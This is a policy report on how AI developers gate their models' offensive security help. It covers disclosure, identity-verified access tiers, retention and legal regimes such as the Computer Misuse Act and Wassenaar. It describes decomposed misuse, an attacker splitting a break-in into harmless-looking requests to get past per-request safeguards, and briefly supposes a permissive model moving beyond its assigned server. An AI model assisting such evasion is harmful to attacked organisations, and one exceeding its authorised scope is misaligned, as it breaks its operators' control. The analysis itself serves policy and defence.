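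The best reply is that such discoveries don't stay private for long. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed treating every kernel security bug found with AI as public, after many duplicate reports. Such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", he wrote in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware. The Linux kernel documentation now contains this rule. The stated reason is that several researchers tend to find the same bug at once, often on the same day, so others are probably already working on exploits and secrecy would protect nobody.

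Peisach (2026) objected in *Documentation*, a message in the same discussion, that even if anyone could find a bug, few people have, and that announcing it before a patch exists draws attackers to it. The kernel developers' rule partly addresses this objection by having reporters publish the fix and a description of the bug but send the reproducer privately to the maintainers.

Torvalds limited his claim to "more or less standard AI tools", so it doesn't support publishing the vulnerabilities that only the most capable model can discover, or helping just anyone find them. Those are the vulnerabilities Anthropic wants to block. The evidence also comes from one of the most closely examined programs in the world. Far fewer people look for flaws in a little-used shopping plug-in, so an attacker who finds one may be the only person who knows about it for years.

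### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Coordinated disclosure also depends on maintainers being able to keep up with the reports. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source projects by 22 May 2026, according to Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza*. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers, who had patched 97 (6%). Some of the unpatched reports were recent, duplicates or about bugs that maintainers had reason to leave alone, so 6% understates how many they will eventually fix. Moussouris, who wrote the post, blamed the slow human work of designing patches and testing that they break nothing else, and she has argued for over a decade that finding bugs was never the hardest part.

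*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models vulnerability reports as a queue. If a project receives 50 valid reports a week and can repair 20, its backlog grows by 30 a week. In the model, overloaded staff also get worse at deciding which reports matter. Finding more flaws then increases what attackers might learn but not how many flaws maintainers repair. The remedies in the model are faster repair, better priorities, less exposed software and fewer connections between systems.

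Supporters of openness could answer that the flood is temporary. Peisach observed that a codebase has only a finite number of bugs, and OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, argued that AI gives defenders a limited window to fix weaknesses accumulated over years. In the queue model, by contrast, new code keeps adding flaws, which seems right for any product still in development. But the product's developers can also screen that code with the same tools before releasing it.

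Defenders can also make whole types of attack harder at once. The security company TrustedSec points out that earlier waves of attacks subsided after the industry turned on firewalls by default and abandoned insecure browser plug-ins. Parameterised queries likewise make SQL injection harder wherever programmers use them.

Too few flaws are being repaired, which is a reason for caution about letting anyone search any code for new ones. It is also a reason to keep help with fixing and testing open, because defenders are falling behind on those steps.

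A patch only helps once people install it. Moussouris cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon in which 31% of the breaches studied in 2025 began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, up from about 5% in 2023. Most of the exploited vulnerabilities already had patches. Automatic updates evidently reach fewer systems than those who argue for publication assume.

### PHP2Shell

Two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, had to be disclosed under pressure in October 2026. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces one of them to a security audit in 2024. PHP's developers could not agree on a fix, and work stalled repeatedly because they feared breaking existing software and knew of no way for an attacker to use the bug to run code on a server. The two bugs drew serious attention only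 after AI companies reviewed PHP in August 2026.

The plan for a coordinated release then failed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details leaked a day before the scheduled disclosure. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches, and mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. Syed and Khan note that Amazon's cloud business saw early attempts but was unsure whether they had worked on real systems, and that the evidence does not show attackers using AI.

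*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The August review does predate the first known attempts to exploit them. It also put pressure on a project that had left one of the bugs unfixed since 2024, and an earlier demonstration of the danger might have removed one reason for the delay. But two months' notice was not enough to get patches out before the attempts began. On 27 October, in her company's blog, *Insights*, Moussouris compared the episode with earlier disclosures involving many organisations, starting with Dan Kaminsky's discovery of a flaw in the internet's address system. Those cases show that people can coordinate the repair of one widespread flaw, but not that they could do it for hundreds at a time.

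### What happened when defenders had the model first

Mosk used public vulnerability records to measure the effect of a capable model on a large scale, comparing large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Large technology companies can apparently handle many more findings than the open-source maintainers in Moussouris's figures, many of whom have far fewer people.

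The share of these firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. It fell because the firms disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities, while the number exploited did not change. Mosk found the drop mainly among flaws that attackers were already using when the firms disclosed them, and suggests that defenders were finding vulnerabilities that attackers had not yet reached. The additional disclosures at least brought no detectable rise in exploitation, as supporters of disclosure would predict.

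Mosk's results are weaker evidence for giving everyone the same help, because they come from a period when the firms repairing the code had a better tool than almost anyone who might attack it. Even the independent researchers who search other companies' software for bounties had to rely on public models.

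## The view that access should depend on who is asking

Since the text of a security request often doesn't show whether a defender or an attacker wrote it, supporters of identity-based access argue that the developer should consider who sent it instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this ambiguity as a reason for the company's scheme.

To base access on who is asking, a developer needs to know who the user is and whether the target's owner has given permission, and be able to trace any misuse to a person. OpenAI follows this reasoning in its rules for approved users, which class dual-use work as abuse when someone does it with malicious intent or without proper authorisation, so the same task can be permitted for one user and forbidden for another.

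Verification can also make helping less damaging than refusing. In the earlier made-up example about withholding help, refusing was the less damaging policy whenever more than about one request in 1,000 came from an attacker. If 10,000 people want help with exploits and 50 of them are attackers, the rate is one in 200, so the developer refuses them all. If it then offers a verified route, and half of the legitimate users and one attacker get through, the approved group has nearly 5,000 people. Only about one in 5,000 is an attacker, so helping the group does less damage than refusing it.

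But an attacker who can pass the check is probably more capable than the 49 who can't. If that attacker does five times the average damage, the advantage disappears.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, while teams that wanted more permissive models had to ask for an invitation. In April the company said it would expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

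OpenAI also began training special models for approved users. The early ones differed from its ordinary models mainly in being more permissive. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Later versions are also better at some of the work. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, to write working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

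The scheme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and red teaming, in which a team imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences.

The gap between the tiers is large because OpenAI restricts security help in two ways. Separate systems screen requests, and the model is trained to refuse some of them. Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model's refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as building exploits and gaining higher-level permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users could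 get, completed 95.0%. The test reveals little about the defensive tasks Blue is meant for, but it shows that Blue approval gave users almost no extra help with offensive work.

As its models have improved, OpenAI now requires more than a verified identity for some of them. Blue covers less of the company's range than its predecessor did. In May, a verified individual could use GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best general model, with relaxed safeguards. By the end of November, Blue users had relaxed safeguards on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the user's organisation had Red approval. Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Red.

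### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran two access schemes. Project Glasswing first gave about 50 organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced roughly 150 more in June. The Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted professionals. Anthropic then replaced the single level of access with three tiers, each of which includes Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

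The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that suspected vulnerabilities are real. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bounty hunters can apply for it themselves. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, they need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, which make up much of the "high-risk dual use" that Anthropic blocks for the public. Only organisations can apply, and each can enrol up to 75 people. A company's own red team must document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of skill, such as professional certificates. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for discovering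 a vulnerability.

Specialized Access is for authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and it allows up to 25 people per organisation. Applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government, and running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company.

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data or devices, and denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, but this rule will mostly catch careless attackers.

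Since October, Anthropic has added the newer Mythos 5.2 and opened applications for defensive products whose customers receive results but cannot instruct the model. It has also changed its target for answering applicants from seven business days for everyone to two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer.

At the start of December 2026 the two schemes compared as follows:

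| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tier open to individuals | Blue | Defense Access |
| Best general model with relaxed safeguards for individuals | GPT-6 Sol or similar, not GPT-6.2 Astra | Mythos 5.2 |
| Exploit development | Red, organisations only | Red Team Access, organisations only |
| Security work for clients | Only through a separate partner programme | After approval of each service or product |
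| Data retention | Zero retention available by separate arrangement | Required, with some exemptions |

Anthropic gives verified individuals its strongest model for a limited range of tasks. OpenAI limits the tasks and the model.

### Keeping records of approved users

Retention means the developer stores a customer's requests and the model's answers for some time after the work is done. Anthropic had already imposed a 30-day retention rule on business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic requires retention throughout the verification programme to monitor for misuse and identify the people responsible. By default, its staff must also be able to review anything that automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support such reviews, so most Bedrock customers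 can't join the programme.

A developer that bases access on identity and relaxes its checks on single requests has to rely more on the user's record. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) makes the similar point that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together.

But a security team's conversations may describe unpatched flaws, and an intruder would learn a lot from a stored copy. Many companies have also promised their customers not to share such data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. Until that system is ready, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join the programme without data retention.

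OpenAI was wary of the same gap in April, when it warned that permissive models might come with limits for customers whose data it does not keep and for those who use its models through another company's platform. It has since relaxed both positions. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced in August that both tiers were available on Bedrock. Customers can also arrange zero retention separately, but for GPT-6 Cyber they generally have to accept Private Safety Processing, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. This system uses automated software to look for patterns across a customer's requests and reports only the type and severity of a suspected problem to OpenAI.

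This protects confidential work but makes accountability harder, because OpenAI's staff can't check whether an alarm was false unless the customer chooses to share the flagged conversation.

### What verification leaves unknown

Checking documents can show who a penetration tester is and perhaps what they have done before, but not whether today's target has agreed to the test. That agreement is often what separates a lawful test from a crime, and a tester with a passport, a certificate and a respectable employer can still attack a company that never hired them.

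Anthropic and OpenAI rely largely on users' word that they have permission to test a system. Anthropic has red teams confirm that they get permission, and OpenAI tells users to test only systems they own or have explicit authority to test. In May, OpenAI acknowledged that broader access would require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

Developers respond that they monitor approved users and can withdraw approval. This should deter people who have a career to lose. It will do less to deter a state-backed group that can supply another plausible employee, and the developer may discover the misuse only after the attack.

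A trustworthy user can still get a harmful result. OpenAI says that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, meaning that the model might do something its user did not want. For example, an approved tester could set a model to work on one server and find that it has moved on to another. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The user's organisation also has to contain the model properly. Kale (2026) objects in *The waitlist is not the control* that a company is not necessarily ready just because a vendor has admitted it.

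### Researchers and organisations left outside

Restricting access this way most obviously disadvantages people who do offensive security work on their own. Someone who reports flaws for bounties may have to prove that an attacker could exploit them. Defense Access lets such a person validate a vulnerability, but neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development. OpenAI says some individuals have Red access as an exception, but it offers no way to apply for an exception.

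Qualified applicants can join quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) published an account by a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and who had approval by the afternoon. The researcher was one early applicant to the older, single-level programme, but the current two-day target suggests that the basic check is still fairly light.

Small testing firms find it harder to qualify for the upper tiers. A firm without an accreditation, a CVE credit or similar proof can still apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and has recent evidence of client work. A skilled tester who has just started a business alone may meet none of these requirements.

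An applicant's location can matter as much as its competence. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This is reasonable because an honest company may have no choice when its government makes a demand, but it means that two equally careful firms can get different answers because of where they work. A foreign company that tests power grids also has to accept a review involving the US government. Anthropic says it is working with that government to make more organisations abroad eligible.

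O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricted access gives large companies a useful head start. He worries about the open-source projects those companies depend on, whose maintainers have no corporate security budget and will receive the reports from other people's tools.

The developers have answered mainly with money and services. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the US and elsewhere. Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software in August, and in October it launched free regular scans for open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026).

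A scan helps a maintainer who would be rejected for the upper tiers or never bother to apply. However, it adds to the backlog unless someone has time to fix what it finds, and it doesn't help an outside researcher who wants to test another company's product. The sums are commitments, so they don't show how many of the people now shut out will get help.

### Stolen accounts and keys

A criminal who can't pass the checks may be able to steal the account of someone who has passed them. Verification makes such an account more valuable, and thieves already reach AI models with stolen API keys, which are strings of characters that a company's programs use in place of a password.

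Both developers have made access harder to steal. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to own a physical security key, a device that proves their identity when they sign in. They must also switch on a stricter account setting that disables passwords and tightens account recovery. OpenAI explains that an attacker who has taken over someone's email or phone number may try to use it to get into their ChatGPT account. Organisations with Red access must use a central sign-in system, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts requests from programs only from network addresses the customer has listed.

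Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in that tier and require a sign-in method that resists phishing. Red Team applicants must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices.

These measures defend well against stolen passwords and leaked keys. They are weaker against an intruder who takes over an approved user's computer after sign-in, or an employee who lends their access to someone else. They also add to the burden on independent researchers. An individual who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may be unable to recover their OpenAI account.

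### Companies as judges of who is a defender

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access had created a new centre of power. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company without access might find fewer flaws than a competitor that had it, no matter how skilled its staff were.

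The developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Axios noted that selective access lets them sell dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from most people, and Shao describes OpenAI's security models as an important part of its effort to win business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell tools that scan code for vulnerabilities while also deciding which other firms may build on their best models. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model directly.

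OpenAI replied in April that it would use objective criteria and identity checks to open the tools to legitimate defenders of all sizes. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Its current rules leave more room for judgement, because OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does say that buying its products does not guarantee access.

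Anthropic publishes a more specific list of evidence for its Red Team tier and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which makes its decisions easier to predict. But it keeps sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and neither company's published rules offer an independent appeal.

Competition somewhat limits a developer's power to decide who gets access. Google now gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards, so a firm that one developer rejects can apply to another. An attacker with convincing credentials can also apply to several developers, and needs to deceive only the least careful one.

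### Do these schemes reduce misuse?

OpenAI did not report in its announcements of February, May and August 2026 how many approved users misused their access, or whether misuse fell. Anthropic's published rules for its programme do not include such figures either. The 95.0% completion rate shows that approved users get much more help. Mosk's study of early access to Mythos Preview found benefits for the firms that had it, but did not measure whether anyone at those firms misused the model.

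Even a count of banned accounts would be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer bans three of 5,000 verified users and 300 of five million ordinary ones. The ban rate is ten times as high among verified users, but they do far more security work, and the developer may watch them more closely. A fairer comparison would be between verified and unverified users who ask for the same kinds of help. It would still miss attackers who downloaded an open-weight model instead of applying, since anyone can run such a model without identification or oversight by its developer.

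## The view that governments should set the line

An AI company earns money when people use its model, but it usually doesn't pay for the damage when someone uses the model to break into a hospital. Suppose looser safeguards would bring a developer $10 million in extra sales and cause $50 million of damage to people who have never used its products. The developer could still profit from loosening them, and a more careful competitor may lose customers. Supporters of public rules conclude that companies should not decide alone how much help their models give with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

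By the same reasoning, a company can also be too strict. When a model helps repair a widely used program, millions of people are safer, but the company that built the model earns only the price of the answer. Public rules could therefore be looser than a company's own in some cases and stricter in others.

Companies also set the line in different places, so an attacker only needs to find the most permissive company. A common rule would prevent this, at least among the companies it covers.

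Governments make mistakes too. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) study how errors by AI developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to an attack. But governments have long experience with dual-use security tools, which criminal law had to distinguish from burglars' equipment well before chatbots existed.

### How criminal law treats hacking tools

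The *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) is a 2001 treaty republished with commentary by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Countries that join must make it a crime to break into a computer, intercept private data, or damage data or systems. Article 6 extends this to people who make, sell, distribute or possess a "device", which can be a computer program, for such crimes.

Two conditions protect most legitimate users. Under the purpose test, someone must have designed or adapted the device primarily to commit one of those crimes. Under the intent test, the accused must also intend someone to use it for such a crime. Article 6 also exempts work such as authorised testing. Countries can opt out of most of the article, but not of the ban on distributing passwords and access codes for criminal use.

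The drafters debated the purpose test at length, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty. Prosecutors could rarely have proved a case if the treaty covered only devices made exclusively for crime, but covering every device would have made guilt depend on intent alone. The drafters compromised by covering devices made "primarily" for crime, which they expected would usually exclude dual-use tools.

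The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 relies more on the person's state of mind. Section 3A creates three offences with a maximum sentence of two years. The first is making or supplying an "article" intending it to help someone commit a computer crime. The second is supplying one while believing that someone is likely to use it that way. The third is obtaining one in order to commit such a crime or to supply it for that purpose. Any program or electronic data can be an article, and there is no separate purpose test.

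A lot therefore depends on the word "likely", which the Act does not define. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Computer Misuse Act* tells prosecutors in England and Wales to consider what the article does and whether the supplier thought about who would use it. Sending a program to a vetted list of security professionals counts more in the supplier's favour than posting it openly. The supplier must believe, and not merely suspect, that criminal use is likely. Prosecutors should ask whether the developer made the article solely for crime, whether legitimate shops sell it, and whether many people use it lawfully. These questions restore much of the purpose test, but as advice to prosecutors rather than as part of the offence.

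Some security researchers want firmer protection. The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) argued that only a change in the law could reassure them. They also worry about the Act's other offences. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, invited outsiders to report flaws in its systems but warned them not to break any law. The Record reported the campaign's view that this left those outsiders open to prosecution.

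### What the tests would mean for a model's answer

The Convention's drafters chose technology-neutral wording so that countries could apply it to future inventions. Even so, the tests assume that a person supplies the tool. Software cannot be guilty of a crime, so a court would have to look at the user and the developer.

The user's legal position is clearer. Suppose someone in the UK asks a model for a script that lists the machines on a network, planning to use it in a break-in. On a plain reading of section 3A, obtaining the script is an offence even though the script is ordinary. Splitting the work into harmless-looking requests would not change this, because the user has the same intent in each request and the Act covers articles that merely assist a crime. Article 6 is narrower. Its purpose test would probably exclude the script, and an explanation of SQL injection is even less like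 a device for committing crimes.

The UK offence therefore covers decomposed misuse, but usually only after the event. Investigators have to find the person and then prove what they intended.

Developers are much harder to prosecute. A company that answers 10,000 security requests and thinks ten come from attackers does not believe any particular answer is likely to assist a crime. A court could conceivably treat the whole model as the article, and the company may well expect someone to misuse it. But the model is on general sale and most people use it lawfully, so the answers to the prosecutors' questions would favour the company. Someone who adapted a model for criminals and sold it to them would be easier to prosecute.

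The Convention makes companies liable if a senior person commits an offence for the company's benefit, or if poor supervision lets an employee commit one. However, an executive who approves weak safeguards has not usually committed a computer crime, and even aiding one requires intending that the crime take place. These offences mostly do not cover developers who are careless but not criminal, which is the main reason to consider rules specific to AI.

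### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments have already tried to restrict hacking tools before anyone misuses them. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of more than 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, and each country applies the controls through its own law. An export control usually requires a seller to get a licence rather than banning the sale.

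The Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were using Western surveillance software against dissidents. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, describes how Britain and France responded by negotiating controls related to "intrusion software" in 2013. The definition covered software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also extracts data or makes a program follow outside instructions. Wassenaar members controlled the products used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

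Plenty of defensive work fits that description. The US Commerce Department's proposed version of the controls, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. The department wrote that the controls would cover some penetration testing products, as well as proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. It also planned to refuse licences by default for products that supported exploits for flaws unknown to the software's maker.

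Security companies and researchers protested. Bratus (2015), a researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that its wording was vague and too broad and would directly affect his research. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States* describes a scenario from other comments, in which a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product but cannot report it immediately. The delay would leave the company's customers exposed, even though the control was meant to protect people from intrusion.

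Civil liberties groups disagreed about what the proposal meant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2015), thought it could restrict exploits and even vulnerability reporting, and pointed out that the UK had applied the same agreement without restricting either. Privacy International replied in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. The department withdrew the proposal, so the harm American researchers reported was mostly a prediction. But if specialists could not agree on what the rule covered, an individual researcher could hardly have been confident.

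The other members rejected narrower wording in 2016, but in December 2017 they agreed to limit part of the controls to software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and to exempt technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Katie Moussouris, who advised the US delegation, welcomed the changes.

The United States then took more than three years to write its own rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) introduced the controls and an exception allowing most cybersecurity exports to most destinations. The definition of vulnerability disclosure covers identifying and analysing a flaw as well as reporting it, according to DLA Piper's *BIS interim final rule* (2021). The bureau finished adjusting the exception in its *Information Security Controls* (2022), more than eight years after the original agreement.

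The 2013 controls classified tools by what they do, which doesn't separate attackers from defenders well because both use the same techniques. The exemptions work better because they depend on why someone is sharing the information. But they would be hard to copy into a rule about a model's answers, because an attacker can claim to be reporting a flaw.

### The US executive order of June 2026

President Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies to AI models rather than to individual answers. It tells federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

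Developers can then join a voluntary framework, under which they can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also choose those partners together with the government.

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the order as a turn towards evaluating models before deployment. It is still far from a licensing system. Some officials had compared an earlier plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the final text explicitly forbids using the order to create mandatory licences.

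Companies reportedly worried that a longer review period in a draft of the order would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. The Washington Times (2026) said that opposition to the draft had been attributed to Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House adviser David Sacks, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Public rules do not remove commercial pressure if companies can influence how governments write them.

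The order therefore measures capabilities and, for companies that volunteer, affects the timing of releases. It does not regulate outputs, require any particular safeguards, or mention decomposed misuse. The closest provision directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That provision would apply however they divided their requests.

The order's defensive measures could matter more than the testing. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, and directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A well-run clearinghouse might reduce the backlog of unrepaired flaws, which restricting a model's answers does not do.

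### The EU Code of Practice

European rules put more emphasis on a developer's safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake produced its safety chapter.

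Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties whether or not they sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. It also considers the safety chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond existing industry practice.

The Code gives particular attention to four risks, including cyber offence and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the Code must follow a structured process, starting with identifying the risks, before major decisions such as releasing a model or beginning a large training run.

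They also have to send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards before putting a model on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure caused by its model, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Code thus covers capabilities, safeguards and releases, but the company decides which security questions its model will answer. None of the four legal duties is specific to decomposed misuse, though a company that recognises it as a route to a serious cyberattack would have to assess and reduce that risk. A company might still honestly report that its safeguards work if it tests them with one request at a time. Much therefore depends on how closely the AI Office examines the tests behind each report.

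### Proposals in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed compulsory powers that the June order lacks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the act, another House bill, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing the most advanced models.

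LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating a safety bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. The draft would also let the government block models it considered unsafe.

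That draft would also override state AI laws. New York and California have already passed laws on the most advanced models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes, so a weak federal law could leave those states with less protection than they have now.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

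Blocking a model or shutting it down controls whether people can use it at all, while federal testing would mainly measure what it can do. Neither is a precise remedy for misuse that is split into requests that look harmless on their own. If an intruder uses a model to write a log parser and a file-copying script, blocking the model also prevents administrators from using it for the same tasks.

A duty of care is more promising because it could apply to safeguards. If an intruder assembled an attack from 50 ordinary requests through one account, a court could consider whether a reasonable developer would have noticed the pattern, without having to find any single answer unlawful. The outcome would depend on the wording of the law and what developers can realistically detect.

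It was unclear whether Congress would pass anything. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that there was no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

### Vague terms, slow revision and limited reach

The Wassenaar dispute showed the risk of vague rules, and terms such as "unsafe" could cause similar problems. A developer that could be penalized for unsafe help, but does not know what a regulator will count as unsafe, has a reason to refuse more requests that are legitimate. The tests in the June order are also classified, so users and outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

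Supporters of public rules can fairly reply that company policies are vague too, and that courts can at least clarify a law over time and hear from people it harms.

A more serious difficulty is that governments revise rules slowly. Countries needed four years to agree on the Wassenaar exemptions, and a law that listed dangerous security questions would be out of date much sooner. Legislators could instead set a general duty and leave an agency to update the tests and thresholds.

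Executive action can be much faster, but harder to predict. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models within days of their release in June and lifted them a few weeks later. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the department under George W. Bush, as saying the current administration's record showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Padilla considered the Biden administration's proposed AI regulations flawed and overly complex, but at least predictable.

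Even a clear and current rule would not cover every model. Moussouris, writing for Luta Security in June, argued that US export controls cannot reach foreign and open-weight systems, and expected many of these to match Anthropic's models within months. A government can forbid companies in its own country from publishing a model's parameters, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

Criminal law can reach further because it applies to the attacker, not the model's developer. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that the Computer Misuse Act can apply to an intruder who is abroad if the target is in England or Wales. It makes no difference which model the intruder used. But the police have to identify the intruder, and another country may have to agree to extradite them.

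## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

All four views came up in a dispute in June 2026. Within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government decided that Fable 5's limits on security work had failed, and it used export controls to stop both models. Many security specialists replied that Fable 5 had only done what defenders need a model to do.

The dispute arose from a report by Amazon researchers in which Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities through ordinary code repair. Amazon did not publish the report, so almost everything the public knows about it comes from Anthropic, from officials who wanted the model withdrawn, and from Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic showed a copy.

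### From release to withdrawal

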